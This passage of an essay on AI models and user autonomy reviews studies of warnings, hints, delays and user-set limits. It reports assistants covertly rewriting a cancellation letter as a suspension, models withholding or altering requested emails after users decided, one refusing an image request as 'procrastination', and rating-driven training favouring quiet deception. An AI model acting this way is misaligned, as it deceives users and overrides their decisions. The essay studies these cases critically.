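**Stating reasons** is easy for an assistant, but there is little evidence that it helps. Buijsman and colleagues report that in tests of popular techniques for explaining AI outputs, users became no better at rejecting wrong answers or accepting right ones. Those techniques describe how a system reached its output, so reasons given in an assistant's ordinary prose might help more. But Landes and colleagues found that people followed moral advice about as readily without good reasons as with them.

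Buijsman and colleagues think warning signals are more promising. With these, users can see when a system is probably unreliable or may have missed something relevant. Their example is NarxCare, which predicts whether patients asking for opioids may be addicted. It counts painkillers that people bought for their pets, so a note identifying prescriptions from vets would help the doctor see when to doubt the prediction. An assistant advising the woman to take the job could add, "This assumes that nobody at home needs you nearby." In C, that sentence would help her notice what the recommendation has left out, which she can't do on her own. Buijsman and colleagues admit that evidence for such signals is still lacking, and an assistant can't warn her about an omission it hasn't detected.

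In *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) doubt that educating users and giving them better estimates of uncertainty will be enough. They argue that designers should also change the AI's role.

**Asking for her view first.** This makes her form a judgement before she sees the assistant's advice. Researchers call techniques that make people stop and think "cognitive forcing functions". Yang cites work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showing that these techniques can reduce overreliance by prompting people to examine AI advice. That evidence is about how people decide while they have the AI, and the techniques might not help them decide better after they lose it.

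Examples from other fields also suggest that the order of work matters. Buijsman and colleagues describe a breast cancer screening trial in which a radiologist and an AI system examined the scans independently, and either could refer a patient for more tests. This saved work and detected more cancers, and the radiologist kept practising the whole task. In another study, by contrast, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft of their reports. The woman could similarly write down her own view of the job and then compare it with the assistant's. However, she may never find out which view was right, as later tests allow in screening.

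Questions can also stop people from doing what they have already decided to do. Yang had 360 Americans work through a fictional investment with an AI assistant whose replies were scripted. They used the assistant to write a letter promoting a start-up, learned that the start-up's lead investor had withdrawn $6,000, chose to pull out, and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. When it simply wrote the letter, 88% of people sent it. When it first asked whether they wanted to hear its opinion, 61% sent the letter, although they could decline the opinion and get the letter at once. When it questioned or opposed the decision, between 47% and 60% sent the letter, depending on the version.

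Some of those people may have been right to pause. Even among those whose assistant complied immediately, 43% later said they would prefer to suspend the investment, so many had not really settled the matter. The result is still a reason to ask for the woman's view before she decides, not afterwards. If she writes, "I've decided to decline the job, please draft the email," the assistant should draft it.

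**Offering hints.** Of these responses, hints have the best evidence of preserving ability. In Bastani and colleagues' mathematics experiment, they largely removed the harm to unaided exam results. A mathematics hint leads to an answer that is correct regardless of who finds it, but a hint about her brother, such as "Have you considered how he felt at the hospital?", may lead her to a verdict the assistant has already reached, which she might then mistake for her own. An honest recommendation would leave her freer than a leading question, because she would know whose view it was.

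**Pointing out a pattern.** None of the experiments discussed here tested the effect of pointing out a pattern on its own. Knowing about a habit is often not enough to change it, as the chess students showed. Pointing it out can also be insulting, as it was when the assistant diagnosed procrastination. A bare count would be less insulting, such as "You have asked me for a recommendation on 31 personal decisions since March." The woman could decide for herself what to make of it. But the assistant would need to remember her conversations to count them, and she may not want that.

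**Delaying.** Designers sometimes call deliberate obstacles such as delays "positive friction". Buijsman and colleagues recommend it to make people more aware of changes in their values, and again say it needs more testing. Knowledge at Wharton suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting how many hints they can request, but the chess experiment tested neither idea.

The one direct test of making users wait for AI help is discouraging. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study an economics text. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some got the tutor only after reading alone for ten minutes, and the rest had no tutor. On a test without AI, the students who had waited scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than those with free access, although the researchers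 had expected the wait to help. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.066), and the students who had waited did no worse than those without a tutor.

Fischer and colleagues found that the students who had waited sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor appeared, while the others gradually began using it as they read. A woman who has to wait until Monday might save up six questions and ask them all that morning. But the students were trying to understand a text, which the tutor could explain. A night's sleep may help someone decide what to do about a quarrel more than ten minutes of reading helps a student understand economics.

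An assistant can't make the woman deliberate by refusing to help. She can ask another assistant or her sister, or leave the knee untreated. Refusal is appropriate when she has asked for it in advance, and perhaps when an adult has set limits for a child. Otherwise it is the most paternalistic response, and no evidence supports it.

The ranking leaves out the most disrespectful response, pretending to comply, because an assistant should never use it. In another version of Yang's experiment, the assistant appeared to comply but wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it. Of the 60 people who received this letter, 45 sent it, and 11 of those 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. As a group, the 60 felt no more questioned or pressured than people whose assistant had done what they asked, so users' annoyance is a poor measure of interference.

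### Limits that the user sets and can lift

Limits that users set for themselves are the response most likely to be acceptable on every account. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn a project's architecture and told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. This is a single report, but the refusal was outwardly the same as those that annoyed other users, except that the programmer had authorised it.

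Frankfurt and Christman could accept such a limit because it helps a person act on the motive she endorses. Meyers could add that choosing and revising limits exercises self-direction, and that the limits leave room for practice. Buijsman and colleagues propose that professionals regularly do a task without AI, as pilots train for emergencies. A user could adapt this proposal, for example by asking the assistant to give no recommendation on every fourth personal decision. Benson and Westlund would not object, because the assistant treats her as someone who can answer for how she lives. Khader's objection does not arise, because nobody has taken away the user's adviser. Oshana would point out that the company could remove the setting. This gives the user a reason to want a guarantee as well, but it is not an objection to the limit.

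Under OpenAI's rules, a user's later instruction overrides an earlier one. If the woman writes on Monday, "Don't tell me what to do about my family," and on Sunday, "Just tell me," the assistant follows the second message and the limit has done nothing. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be warier of instructions that unlock behaviour than of instructions that make it more conservative, which slightly favours keeping the limit. Neither rule was meant for this problem. A company could solve it by storing the limit as an account setting that outranks messages in the chat. Changes to the setting could take effect after a day, like the return of the password that her friend was keeping.

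The limits work differently in the four variants.

- In A, she might set no limits, or only one about her family. She loses nothing by having the option.
- In B, they give her what she lacked, which is a way to make her resolution last until Sunday. This is where they are most useful.
- In C, she approves of her habit and sees no reason to limit it. The option is harmless but will probably go unused.
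- In D, a fifteen-year-old has little basis for choosing limits, because she has never learned what she would be protecting.

The result in C is awkward for competence theorists, because limits do least for an adult whose judgement has declined most. The assistant could do a little more. It could give her a few recommendations to assess, some of them flawed, show her the results and then mention that she can set limits. If she saw that she had missed most of the flaws and still wanted to carry on, procedural theorists would be satisfied. Meyers could say that she was still less autonomous than before, but Meyers's account doesn't imply that anyone may force her to practise, and Mill would have objected if they tried. A response can therefore be acceptable on every account without repairing the loss that some of them describe.

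A stronger default is justified for D. A child's right to an open future supports having the assistant ask for her view first and offer hints. Her parents could adjust this default, and it would end when she becomes an adult. OpenAI already gives its models separate principles for teenagers, so it is feasible to set different defaults by age. As OpenAI summarises them, those principles are mainly about safety, relationships and the involvement of trusted adults, but they could also cover practice in making decisions. Anthropic requires users of its Claude.ai service to be over 18, but Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may still talk to minors.

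### Training on immediate approval

A company could write a good policy on reliance and then undo it in training. Suppose a thousand people ask an assistant whether to apologise to a relative. The assistant gives half of them a verdict and asks the other half what they think. If the verdicts receive more thumbs up and the company trains its model on those ratings, the model will ask fewer questions, even though nobody at the company decided that users should think less. This worry is realistic because Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations received higher ratings.

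Companies also adjust their products to users' preferences in other ways. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the default time one of its models spent reasoning, after observing that users preferred faster responses. A February update made another model better at putting the most important information first when people asked for advice. Both changes are reasonable, and busy people will welcome them, but someone who reads the recommendation in the first line has less reason to read the considerations below it.

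Immediate ratings could also favour deceptive resistance over honest resistance. In Yang's experiment, people felt more questioned and pressured when the assistant openly challenged their decision than when it quietly changed their letter. Training on such reactions would discourage open challenges more than quiet changes.

Companies should therefore also collect later judgements. They could ask users after three months whether they are glad of how they have used the assistant, and test a sample of volunteers without it. Companies should also take the limits users set into account when interpreting ratings. If the woman gives a thumbs down on Sunday because the assistant kept to the limit she set on Monday, the company should not count it against the reply unless she also lifts the limit. Asking users later is less reliable in C, where she may still be glad because she can't see what she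 has lost, so the tests without the assistant would be particularly important for people like her.

Immediate ratings should still count for something, because models can resist too much as well as too little. Yang had several models discuss a personnel decision with a simulated executive, who then reversed the decision and asked for an email carrying out the new one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a usable email in only 4 of 45 runs, although Anthropic's guidance is to voice concerns and then respect the user's wishes. GPT-5.5 wrote one in all 45. But in another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation not to take his company public, and GPT-5.4 changed that decision to a postponement in 13 of 15 runs and withheld the email in the other two. The user whose assistant refused to make one more image and called the request procrastination had good reason to be annoyed, and a thumbs down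 is a quick way to tell the company.
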